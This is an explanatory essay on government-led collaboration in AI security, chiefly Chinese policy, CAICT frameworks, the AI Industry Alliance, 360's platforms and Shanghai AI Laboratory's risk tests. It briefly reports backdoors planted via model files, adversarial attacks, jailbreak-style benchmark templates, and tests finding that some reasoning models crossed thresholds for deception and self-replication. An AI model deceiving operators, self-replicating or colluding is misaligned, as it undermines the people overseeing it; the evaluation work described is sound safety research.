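# Government-led collaboration between companies, universities and research institutes on AI security technology

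## What the model is and why a government would lead it

In government-led collaboration on AI security, a public body chooses the research problems, and companies, universities and research institutes work on them together. The aim is to develop technology that protects AI systems from attack and misuse, or that keeps them from causing harm by their own behaviour. Chinese policy describes the arrangement in four parts: the government leads, companies are the main body, the market gives direction, and industry, universities and research institutes collaborate. France, Britain and the United States run programmes with some of the same parts under other names.

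The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), as the English translator of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) explains. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued this policy with seven other agencies. The ministry's research list mixes safety and security. The same passage calls for work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and spotting adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model), and for models that are easier to explain and hallucinate less.

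English usage is not settled either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines AI security as the intersection of cybersecurity and AI, which sounds narrower than *anquan*. But it also includes containing AI agents that may themselves be malicious, which many researchers would call a safety problem.

### The four parts in practice

"Government-led" means that a public body chooses the problems, convenes the partners, and pays for or steers the work. It need not do any research itself. In AI, the public body starts from a weak position because a small number of private companies now control the most capable systems. Gekker and colleagues point out that earlier security partnerships mostly concerned technology the government was developing, so officials could set security requirements from the start. To lead the AI companies, a government has to offer something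 they lack, such as money, secure sites or intelligence about attackers, or use its power to regulate.

"Enterprise as main body" means that companies, rather than state institutes, carry out most of the development and put the results to use. The phrase describes who invests and who does the work, but does not specify who decides. English translations vary. CERNET's *China to give more support to innovation of enterprises* (2006), a news report from China's education and research network, uses "main body", while later translations use "main players" and "mainstay".

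Market orientation means that funders choose and judge projects by whether users or customers will adopt the result. Of the model's features, this one fits security least well. The *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要（2006━2020年）*, the medium- and long-term science plan issued in 2006 by the State Council, China's cabinet, sets different tests for market-facing and public-interest research. Under the plan, evaluators should judge market-facing research by the intellectual property it yields and its contribution to industrial competitiveness, and public-interest research by whether it meets public needs and by its social benefit. AI security includes both kinds. A bank will buy a filter that catches deepfaked customers, but it is harder to identify a buyer for a test of whether a model deceives its operators.

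Industry-university-research collaboration, *chanxueyan* (产学研) in Chinese, is joint work by companies, universities and research institutes. The term covers anything from running a shared laboratory to being listed together on a report. One Chinese example in AI security is *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues, 2020), a framework published two years after a Chinese white paper on the subject. MIIT's cybersecurity bureau guided the work, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) led the drafting. Its partners were Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the AI company RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CAICT and the Academy's institute are both state research bodies, and no university was listed. The framework offers companies guidance on building up their defences step by step, a modest but useful result for such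 a collaboration.

### The wording in official texts

All four ideas already appear in neighbouring sentences of the 2006 plan, but at two levels and not as a single slogan. The State Council describes the national innovation system as a whole as government-led, with the market playing the basic role in allocating resources. Within it is a narrower system for technological innovation, in which companies are the main body and industry, universities and research institutes work together. One reason it gives for this arrangement is that innovation will stay market-oriented only if companies are the main body. The State Council never proposed that companies should lead all research, since it puts institutes and universities at the core of a separate system for producing knowledge and gives defence research its own system.

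Under the plan, companies should organise projects in fields with clear prospects of market use, with universities and institutes taking part. Public money should go mainly to work that the market cannot handle well, including basic research, frontier technology, public-interest research and key technologies that a whole industry shares. Companies should therefore lead work on security tools that have paying customers, while public money should fund tools that everyone needs but nobody buys. The plan gives less guidance on who should lead the publicly funded work.

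Around 2009 a shorter phrase appeared in the *国家技术创新工程总体实施方案*, the implementation plan for a national technology innovation project. The phrase makes companies the main body of innovation, takes the market as the guide, and combines industry, universities and research institutes, but it omits "government-led". The plan acknowledged that companies had not yet become the main body of innovation and that ties between industry and research were loose and short-lived.

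The same three parts recur in Xinhua's *党的十九大报告* (2017), the bilingual text of the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress, but the collaboration is now to be a "deep integration". The phrase again leaves out the government. In 2015, companies already accounted for 78% of national research and development spending and 80% of research staff, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *“十三五”国家技术创新工程规划*, its innovation plan for 2016 to 2020. Those figures cover the whole economy and do not measure how much companies spent on security.

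Policy texts on AI use the wording more sparingly. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) is a draft plan for AI standards in which security and governance form one of six branches. It contains two of the four parts, enterprises as the mainstay and market orientation. In the main text of the 2026 opinions on manufacturing, MIIT and its partner agencies call their approach "market-led" and do not use the four-part formula. The formula is best read as a composite of the government's lead over the national system and a three-part phrase about how technology develops within it. None of the texts described here applies the full formula to AI security.

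### Why companies may underinvest

The case for a government lead rests on the claim that companies that sell AI will buy too little security technology, even though they have reason to want better tools. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI security governance, describes defences as still exploratory and the testing of AI systems as increasingly difficult.

Suppose a defence tool costs 60 to build and is worth 20 to each of six companies, for a total of 120, twice its cost. No company will build it alone, because it would spend 60 to gain 20. If several companies share the cost equally, what each pays and gains depends on how many join. The table shows these amounts, first without public money and then with the government paying half.

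| Members | Each pays | Each gains | Each pays, half subsidised | Each gains, half subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −40 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Without a subsidy, a group of three members breaks even, and a group needs at least four to gain. If the government pays half the cost, two are enough. This helps because two competitors can reach an agreement more easily than four.

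However, a company may benefit from the tool without joining the group or paying for it. Economists call this benefit a spillover, and waiting for it free riding. If the tool becomes available to everyone, an outsider gains the full 20. With all six companies in the group, each gains 10. If one leaves, it gains 20 instead, and the other five still build the tool. Another can leave for the same reason. Companies stop leaving when four remain, because three members would gain nothing and the project would probably collapse. Every company would rather be one of the two outsiders than one of the four that pay. A half subsidy lowers the number that must pay to two, but each company would still rather be one of the four that wait.

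The members could respond by keeping the tool to themselves, but much of its value would then be lost. If two subsidised members share it with nobody, the tool is worth 40 in total but costs 60, with 30 coming from the members and 30 from the public. Society loses 20 unless people outside the six companies also benefit. With the same subsidy and open access, the tool is worth 120, so the terms of access can matter more than the size of the grant.

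The other complication arises when a company values the tool at 70 and would have built it anyway, for a gain of 10. If the government pays half, the company gains 40 but builds the same tool. The research has no additionality, meaning that it did not depend on public support. The government's 30 has replaced 30 of private money, which economists call crowding out. Officials cannot see these valuations, and a company that values the tool at 70 has every reason to act as if the figure were 20. Economists have measured how often subsidies go wrong in this way in older research programmes. An official can limit the waste by attaching a condition, for instance that the company must share a tool it would otherwise have kept private. The subsidy then pays for access and should be judged on that basis.

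Competition law also impedes cooperation, or companies fear that it does, and the arithmetic leaves this out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that leading AI companies are in a race that may push safety work aside, a collective action problem in which all would do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect. The paper lists ways they could cooperate, including joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, and pooled computing power for safety work. However, an agreement among rivals to share information or hold back a product can look like a cartel, and Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action deters cooperation even where the fear is unfounded. The paper proposes new legislation and official guidance on what is allowed. A government that convenes the companies itself can give them some assurance about this,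 although convening them does not change the law.

### What companies can reach alone

Companies will pay for some AI security without a subsidy. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, can represent billions of dollars of investment, and their owner loses directly if someone steals them. It is unclear how much protection owners will pay for out of self-interest.

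Gekker and colleagues use a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. They estimate that AI companies can reach level 3, defence against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about one year with private investment, and level 4, defence against highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years. They estimate that level 5, defence against a state with a budget of billions of dollars, would take at least five years, and they consider active help from national security agencies necessary to reach it.

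They give two kinds of reason for a government to lead. The first is the spillover problem, where each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes increasingly to the country and less to the company. Government funding can solve this. The second is that a private company lacks the authority to run a classified site or conduct counterintelligence against foreign spies, however large its budget. At level 5, the government therefore has to take part in the work as well as pay for it.

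The estimates also matter for additionality, which is whether a subsidy produces work that would not have happened without it. If companies can reach level 3 within a year on their own money, a subsidy for level 3 would risk paying for work they were about to do anyway. But the estimates only cover what companies can afford, and companies may not choose to spend the money.

Gekker and colleagues propose five kinds of partnership. Governments and companies could build secure computing centres together, have government experts attack a company's defences to test them, fund long-range research, write security standards, or share the cost of protection directly. They want joint governance with independent audits so that neither side dominates. Besides subsidies, they say governments could set a minimum legal security requirement for all AI companies, which would remove the advantage of the company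 that spends least on security, and could buy only from companies that have reached a given level of security.

Their evidence is structured expert opinion. Fourteen participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven more experts rated how hard each would be to carry out. Public-private partnerships came sixth in importance but were not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking in which organisational complexity and coordination demands count against a priority. So the experts thought partnerships important, but evidently also hard to set up or less neglected than other tasks. The timelines for the security levels are less well supported than the ranking, because individual authors wrote the detailed analyses after the workshop.

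Three of the authors also have a conflict of interest because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The authors' disclosure lists public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave its peer reviewers this disclosure and asked them to check whether the conflict had influenced the paper. The conflict doesn't make the argument for level 5 wrong, and the point about state authority is hard to dispute, but the figures in years are rough.

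### The instruments

A government can lead with several instruments, and most programmes combine them. A grant pays a team in advance for research it has proposed. Grants suit open-ended questions, where nobody can specify the result, but they give the funder little control once the money is paid. Matched funding, such as the half subsidy in the example above, also requires the company to put in its own money, often the same amount. The company's contribution is evidence that it wants the result, but does not prove that it would not have done the research without help.

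A prize pays only after the work is done, and only to a team that completes the task the organiser set, so the entrants bear the cost of failure. Teams without savings may stay away unless the organiser also pays the more promising ones along the way. Under a research contract, the government buys specified work with milestones and tests. It can write ownership of the results into the terms, but it has to know fairly exactly what to ask for.

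In a consortium agreement, the members settle who may join, what each contributes and who may use the results. This can require little cash, because members often contribute computing time, access to models or staff time instead. A designated platform is a company or institute that the government names to run shared facilities for a whole field. The status may be worth more to the company or institute than any payment, but rivals have to trust that it will not favour its own products.

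Chinese policy also lowers companies' costs and supports their sales. In the 2006 plan, the State Council offered larger tax deductions for research, faster depreciation of research equipment, and a promise that the government would be the first buyer of certain domestic products. In their 2026 opinions, MIIT and its partner agencies encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and model use. They also plan a national innovation centre and several key laboratories for AI. The 2026 measures support AI in manufacturing generally, and companies need not spend their vouchers on security.

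### Five questions for any programme

Two programmes with the same official description can work quite differently. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who chooses the problems? A ministry may pick a problem that no company would have picked, which is the main reason for having it lead. It may also pick one that its company advisers were already working on.

2. Who pays, and in what form? Cash, computing time and official status create different obligations, and a company that contributes access to its model can withdraw it more easily than a cash payment already made.

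3. Who does the work? "Enterprise as main body" may describe engineers building a tool, or company names on a document that a state institute drafted.

4. Who gets access to the results, and who owns them? In the cost-sharing example this decides whether 60 of spending yields a tool worth 40 or one worth 120.

5. Who judges the results, and who adopts them? The companies that took part know the technology best, and they also have the strongest interest in a favourable verdict. Adoption is a separate test, since a tool can pass every evaluation and still have no users.

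## China's company-run platforms and industry alliance

In 2018 CAICT, the state research institute, published a white paper on AI security that proposed much of what Chinese officials and companies have tried since. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives excerpts in English. CAICT described China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations, and said that security research lagged behind research on applications. It asked for more investment in security and for support to help research institutes, AI companies and cybersecurity companies study attacks and defences and build platforms where teams could practise both.

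CAICT paired AI companies with cybersecurity companies because together they could build better tools for finding software flaws and detecting attacks. The AI companies understood machine learning, while the cybersecurity companies had databases of these flaws and past incidents and knew where customers needed protection.

CAICT proposed that research institutes and technology companies develop testing methods together and gradually pool their test samples in shared libraries. It also wanted third-party testing and a public platform to certify AI products. A shared library gives companies an incentive to free ride, because each can use the others' samples without contributing its own. A public body can address this by collecting the samples itself or by giving access only to companies that contribute.

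CAICT's definition of AI security covers both reducing the risks of AI and using AI for cybersecurity and public security. Its examples of such uses include censoring online information and monitoring public opinion. CAICT encouraged AI companies to work with public security companies on these applications.

### The 2020 framework

The AI Security Framework followed two years later. CAICT drafted it with four companies and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wei and colleagues wrote that companies were focusing on developing and running AI products and investing relatively little in security. Most defences were still in academic research or small trials.

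The drafters adapted the five levels of capability in their step-by-step guidance from a scale that Robert M. Lee of the US cybersecurity organisation SANS published in 2015 for ordinary computer systems.

1. Architecture security: developers build protection into the system, for instance by training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.
2. Passive defence: the company adds protective components around the finished system, such as a detector that screens inputs.
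3. Active defence: security specialists monitor the running system and respond to incidents.
4. Threat intelligence: the specialists collect information about attackers and use it to update the defences.
5. Counterattack: the company traces attackers and takes legal action against them.

Each level is harder to reach than the one before and returns less for the money. According to the framework's drafters, the technology available in 2020 supported only the first two of the five levels, and the other three needed more joint research by universities and industry.

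The framework lists 27 drafters without their employers and does not name each chapter's authors, so it is difficult to establish who wrote what. The examples in the text are a better guide to what each partner contributed.

| Partner | Tools and findings in the framework |
|---|---|
| CAICT | Led the drafting and counted research papers on each topic |
| RealAI | A platform that tests image-recognition models against adversarial examples, and software that lets organisations train a model together without exchanging their data |
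| Baidu | A testing toolkit, a layered defence for self-driving cars, and a demonstration that a specially made picture on the back of a car can hide it from a self-driving system |
| Tencent | The first security flaw found in TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building AI models, and a demonstration of a backdoor planted through a model file |
| 360 | Two tools that search AI software for flaws, and 24 TensorFlow flaws found with them |
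| Academy institute | No tool or finding credited to it |

360's contribution is the easiest to check. Its tools use fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find those that make it fail. In November 2020 the CVE database, an international public register of software flaws, listed 37 in TensorFlow, 24 of them found by 360. This work was a public good because anyone who used TensorFlow could benefit, including 360's competitors. But according to the framework, 360 had already disclosed risks in such software in 2017, so the collaboration publicised this line of work but did not start it.

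The companies also had an interest in the contents, because they helped write guidance that presents their own products as examples. The drafters included rival tools from Google, IBM and the University of Tübingen, but they did not run the tools through a common test, so readers cannot tell from the guidance which work best.

There is little sign that companies used the framework, and its clearest influence was on CAICT's own later work. CAICT produced a 2022 edition, and its January 2026 report on AI security governance names that edition as one of its foundations. The report describes the security practices of many companies but does not mention any that adopted the five levels. CAICT has since moved to a different scheme, which sets out management and technical tasks for those who develop, deploy and use AI.

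### The industry alliance

Most of CAICT's later work with companies has gone through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, studied its membership for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CAICT and other institutions founded the alliance in October 2017 under the leadership of the national planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. It was meant to help carry out the national AI development plan that the State Council had issued that year, so security was only one of its subjects.

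The alliance claimed 630 members at the time of the study, and its published list named 567. Of these, 511 were companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government bodies. By April 2025 it had 1,164 members, according to Huanqiu's *360获评中国人工智能产业发展联盟年度突出贡献成员单位* (2025), a report on the website of the state-owned newspaper *Global Times*.

The membership figures only partly support the official description of the alliance as market-driven and dominated by companies. State-owned companies and government bodies made up 9% of the 350 ordinary members and 19% of the 189 board members, but nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold infer that the alliance probably follows the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. They also note that state-owned companies do not always obey orders from above, so the inference, though reasonable, is uncertain.

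The alliance passes policy on to companies through conferences, training and competitions. It hosted 40 AI conferences in 2019. Its competitions can also direct public money to companies that work on favoured subjects. In 2018 the start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. A start-up's survival can depend on sums of this size, which are small for a large company.

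Company views reach officials mainly through ten working groups on subjects such as standards, regulation and intellectual property. The groups collect input from public and private members and publish white papers. Government bureaus and universities worked with Baidu, Tencent and Huawei on a 2020 paper about patents. Luong and Arnold do not trace any company proposal from a working group to a ministry's decision, so the evidence for influence in this direction is weaker. The alliance argued that third-party platforms such as itself should take the lead on AI chip standards, ahead of individual companies.

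Alliance members still base their products on customer demand. Luong and Arnold identified 158 members that worked only on AI. The largest group, 29%, sold business services such as AI-based marketing and consulting, which were not among the product categories in the government's action plan for the industry. Only 2% made general-purpose AI tools. The alliance can spread security practices among companies that apply AI, but few of its members build the underlying systems.

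Some Chinese industry alliances also help the Communist Party with "Party building" by brokering agreements that bring Party officials and committees into the governance of private member companies. One alliance in Guangzhou arranged several such agreements between its private and state-owned members. An alliance can therefore become a channel for political supervision as well as technical advice, though Luong and Arnold, who describe the practice, give no example from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

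### 360's national platform

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) relied on designated platforms, each run by one company. Its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019) sets out the rules, which cover AI in general and come close to the full Chinese formula. Applications drive the work, companies are the main actors, and the platforms are organised on market principles, with local governments, research institutes and universities taking part. The ministry selects the platforms and can close them.

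A company applies to run a platform in a narrowly defined field, and a panel of experts examines its proposal. The panel may include people who run existing platforms. In principle, the ministry approves one platform for each field.

On 29 August 2019 the ministry named ten companies, including 360, which it chose to build a platform around its "security brain". The only cybersecurity company among the ten was 360, according to Huanqiu's *360安全大脑入选国家新一代人工智能开放创新平台* (2019). The security brain combines human experts, attack data and AI to detect threats to computer networks. It is therefore mainly AI for cybersecurity, although Huanqiu presented the designation as proof that 360 led the field of AI security.

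Under the rules, the host company is the main funder of its platform, though it may charge for technology. The ministry and provincial governments offer policy support, but the rules did not promise 360 a fixed grant. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) reports that companies with this kind of status receive official endorsement, support from national and local government, and access to regional projects and public data. In return, the government expects them to make standards easier to coordinate. It is unclear how many of these benefits 360 received.

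A company that hosts a platform must commit money, staff and infrastructure over the long term. It must offer open services to other organisations, build standard test datasets for its field and help smaller companies develop and test products. It must also report each year to the ministry through the provincial science department. The rules do not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether 360 built the test datasets.

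Since 2023, 360 has helped build and run an industry ministry platform for large AI models, which opened in October 2024. By April 2025 it hosted more than 2,600 open-source models and gave access to over 100 Chinese model services, according to Huanqiu's report on the alliance. The platform is a substantial shared resource, but it exists mainly to help companies find and try out models. 360 has also built tools that protect AI itself. Huanqiu's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025) describes a product that sits outside models and guards them, as well as security functions inside 360's software for building AI agents.

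In June 2026, the company released Tulongfeng, a group of AI agents that find software flaws. One agent may map likely targets while others follow data through the code, and the system then writes and runs an attack to confirm each flaw. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability and that China could not wait for them to catch up. *让Agent挖漏洞* (Li, 2026) reports Zhou's estimate that a model that scores 80 points alone can reach 90 when software manages its tools, knowledge and cooperation with other agents.

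By then Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, according to CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Microsoft acknowledged several, including a Windows flaw that had gone unnoticed for five years and an Excel flaw that had lasted ten. 360 is therefore producing useful security technology, but it is harder to credit the 2019 designation for this. The company presents Tulongfeng as the result of two years of its own research and twenty years of experience with attacks, and it might well have built the system without the designation.

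The release also shows that national priorities can override open service. Zhou presented Tulongfeng as a match for Mythos, a model that finds software flaws. Its developer, the US company Anthropic, had shared it with a limited group of mostly American companies. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 described Mythos as a strategic capability that China could not afford to lack. 360 then gave important domestic technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure priority access to its own tools. Restricting such a tool is reasonable because attackers could use it too, but a small company outside the favoured group gets less from it than one would expect from the 2019 rules on shared services.

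The state is also an important customer. In October 2025, 360 won a 132 million yuan contract for an AI centre in Wuhan, according to Huanqiu's *三六零1.32亿元中标武汉AI基地项目,两月连获三单加速AI布局* (2025). The buyer was a state-owned company only months old. The project includes a security cloud, computing equipment, government services and a training academy. For 360, market orientation can therefore mean winning government tenders, and the public buyer may be considering local development as well as security.

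### Faster rules and shared tests

In its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks, CAICT argues that laws take a long time to write and often lag behind technology, while industry bodies can respond to new risks faster by revising standards and tools. The alliance's record gives this some support. CAICT began setting up a safety governance committee within the alliance in December 2023, and 360 later served as a deputy leader. The alliance launched a shared test of large models in April 2024 and published a set of safety commitments in December 2024.

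The test, called the AI Safety Benchmark, is the closest thing to the shared sample libraries that CAICT proposed in 2018. It launched with more than 500,000 test inputs on content safety and over 80 templates for prompts designed to make a model misbehave. By January 2026, more than 30 organisations had joined the work, and the collection had more than a million items. It covers about 30 types of risk and uses over 20 methods of attack. A separate set of more than 15,000 items, in nine programming languages, tests models that write code.

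A large collection is useful to a developer that could not assemble one alone, but its size is weak evidence that a good score predicts safe behaviour. One of the test's stated purposes is to keep models within China's compliance limits, so a high score partly reflects how well a model follows content rules. CAICT admits in its 2026 report that the industry still has no authoritative, unified system of tests. Organisations disagree on methods, datasets and measures, and their results are hard to compare.

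By the end of 2020, Chinese bodies were also working on a standard for assessing the security of machine learning algorithms and another for testing face recognition against adversarial attacks, according to Wei and colleagues. CAICT is now leading an industry standard on how organisations manage AI risks. Early standards give companies a common vocabulary and help buyers know what to ask for, but they can also commit companies to methods before anyone knows whether they work. Neither the 2020 framework nor the 2026 report shows how many companies follow the standards it lists.

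The safety commitments cover six areas: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier risks. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. In July 2025, only seven months after the commitments were published, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including how they organise their safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and respond to emergencies. That is an average of fewer than three practices per company, but it gives outsiders specific practices to ask about.

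Nobody has yet systematically checked these disclosures. CAICT writes that the industry could in future use controlled trials and third parties to establish whether they are true and whether the measures work. It points to a pilot in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation had companies from several countries test their systems under a common framework and then published the lessons. CAICT drafted the commitments, hosts the disclosures and leads the shared test, so it has more reason than an independent evaluator would to want the scheme to look successful.

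Information sharing is also incomplete. CAICT says that data on flaws, past cases and defensive techniques remain scattered among companies, and that most companies facing a problem cannot draw on others' experience. The 2018 white paper set out to change this, so progress here has been slow. CAICT is building a database of AI flaws and a procedure for reporting them.

The 2026 report shows what kinds of AI security work companies have been willing to do. The Postal Savings Bank of China built a filter that screens customers' messages and its model's answers. The financial technology company Ant developed a detector for face-swapping fraud and reports accuracy above 98% on several test sets. Both companies had commercial reasons for this work. When CAICT discusses tests for models that deceive their operators, all its examples come from Western organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and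 Apollo Research. Some Chinese organisations do work on frontier risks, such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the contrast is consistent with companies first developing tools that have a clear buyer.

### Status and surveillance

Companies can benefit from joining an alliance without doing any security work. Luong and Arnold found that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance included companies with very little AI activity, such as the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and the device maker Phicomm. Members can gain contacts with investors, suppliers and officials, and membership in some local alliances also helps them get subsidies. Hangzhou required companies to take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies, and Wuhan reserved some AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance members.

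Such rules reward companies for joining, whatever they contribute afterwards. The alliance also gives out honours, and named 360 an outstanding member for 2024. Nobody has surveyed members about their motives, so the number that joined mainly for status is unknown. An investment firm may have good reasons to follow AI policy, but the growth from 567 listed members to 1,164 is poor evidence of more security research. Luong and Arnold concluded in 2021 that the effect of industry alliances on Chinese AI was uncertain.

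Outside checks on products are also rare. When 360 presented its flaw-finding tools, Ofonagoro (2026) noted in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* that it was unclear how anyone abroad could access them or verify the comparison with Mythos. Confirmation by Microsoft and the regulators shows that the tools find real flaws, but not how many they miss. A shared test on the same software could measure that.

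The evidence for mixed aims is stronger in policy and membership than in the security tools. About 19% of the alliance's AI-only companies worked on voice, face or other visual recognition, which Luong and Arnold classed as potentially useful for surveillance. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists Hikvision for video sensing, Megvii for image sensing and Yitu for computer vision among the ten platform companies of 2019. The science ministry gave these makers of cameras and recognition systems the same status as the company it chose for cybersecurity.

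Days after its designation, 360 agreed to build a version of the security brain with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Huanqiu's *360与公安部展开合作 "公安版"安全大脑呼之欲出* (2019) describes cooperation on detecting network threats and sharing intelligence about attackers. These are protective tasks, and police networks need defending like any others. But the institute's representative also said that there was a lot of room for cooperation and that police use of information technology extended to maintaining public order. The agreement shows how easily a programme can move from defending networks to wider police work, though it does not prove that 360 built surveillance tools under its platform title.

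## China's state-backed laboratories and AI safety association

China also organises AI safety research around universities, government-backed laboratories and ministry institutes. Companies join later, usually to help write standards or as developers of the models that the laboratories test. They have little reason to start this research because much of it has no paying customer.

### The national association

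The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

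A small group of experts with good government connections is credited with promoting the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, had warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity if nobody acted. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. When Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, these experts saw an opportunity to create a Chinese one. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding for the role, and some set up institutes or websites in anticipation.

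In the end many of the main candidates joined a single network. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a news report from a research centre at Tsinghua University, names eight founders:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- three research centres, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
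- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

None of them is a company, whereas companies dominate the industry alliance. CCID's presence surprised Singer and colleagues because it has done little work on AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or advocate for industrial development among members mostly concerned with safety.

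A network had political advantages over a new institute. The government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai or between rival professors, and it could decide later which body, if any, should oversee advanced AI. The members kept their own staff and work. Canada, France and India had already divided the role of such an institute among existing organisations.

The association mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the international network of safety institutes initially left China out, and that the association gave China a candidate for a seat. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it would test models itself or impose requirements on Chinese developers. In mid-2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had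 started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

Fu said the association had government support, but it is also unclear which agency gave it. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. At the launch, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe and for more investment in safety technology. It addressed these proposals to governments and scientists in general and did not assign them to particular members.

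In July 2026 the association held a closed workshop during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao described Tsinghua's progress on automated tests of advanced models, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading safety capability. The association said it would continue to advance research on safety evaluation and promote standards, which goes somewhat beyond diplomacy. But its members, not the association itself, had done the research presented, and the organisers announced no joint test or new funding. This fits a prediction by Singer and colleagues that the association's real effect would come from the added influence of its member institutions.

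### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the member that most clearly connects research, companies and official standards. It is state-backed, though how much of its public money goes to safety is unclear. It trains its own language models and tests other developers' models. It is also a founding member of the China Cyberspace Security Association's committee on AI security governance, along with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the national internet emergency response centre. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that the committee started with 58 organisations, including universities.

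The laboratory's best-known safety project is a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* discusses the framework and the tests that followed. The laboratory published its first results in July 2025, covering seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

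The testers set two limits for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is fit for routine use with monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or use. The testers derived the lines by asking where a model would run, who might cause harm with it and which abilities they would need. Two models with the same test score can therefore pose different risks if one is open to anyone and the other is not.

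No model crossed a red line in 2025, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models crossed it. Most models were above the yellow line for manipulation because they were effective at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line. A test can show that a model knows dangerous facts without showing that a novice could use them to make a weapon.

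In February 2026 the researchers published a narrower update. They added a self-replication test in which the model had limited resources, and observed the AI agent OpenClaw interacting with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. They also tested safeguards against the risks they had found.

The reassuring results of 2025 are already out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The platform and the laboratory measure risk differently, so the change does not show that models moved from one of the laboratory's zones to another.

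The laboratory has some influence over the standards that companies may later have to meet, though it cannot order a company to stop at a red line. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a working group on AI safety standards under Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's cybersecurity standards committee. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. No company is represented in the leadership. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive.

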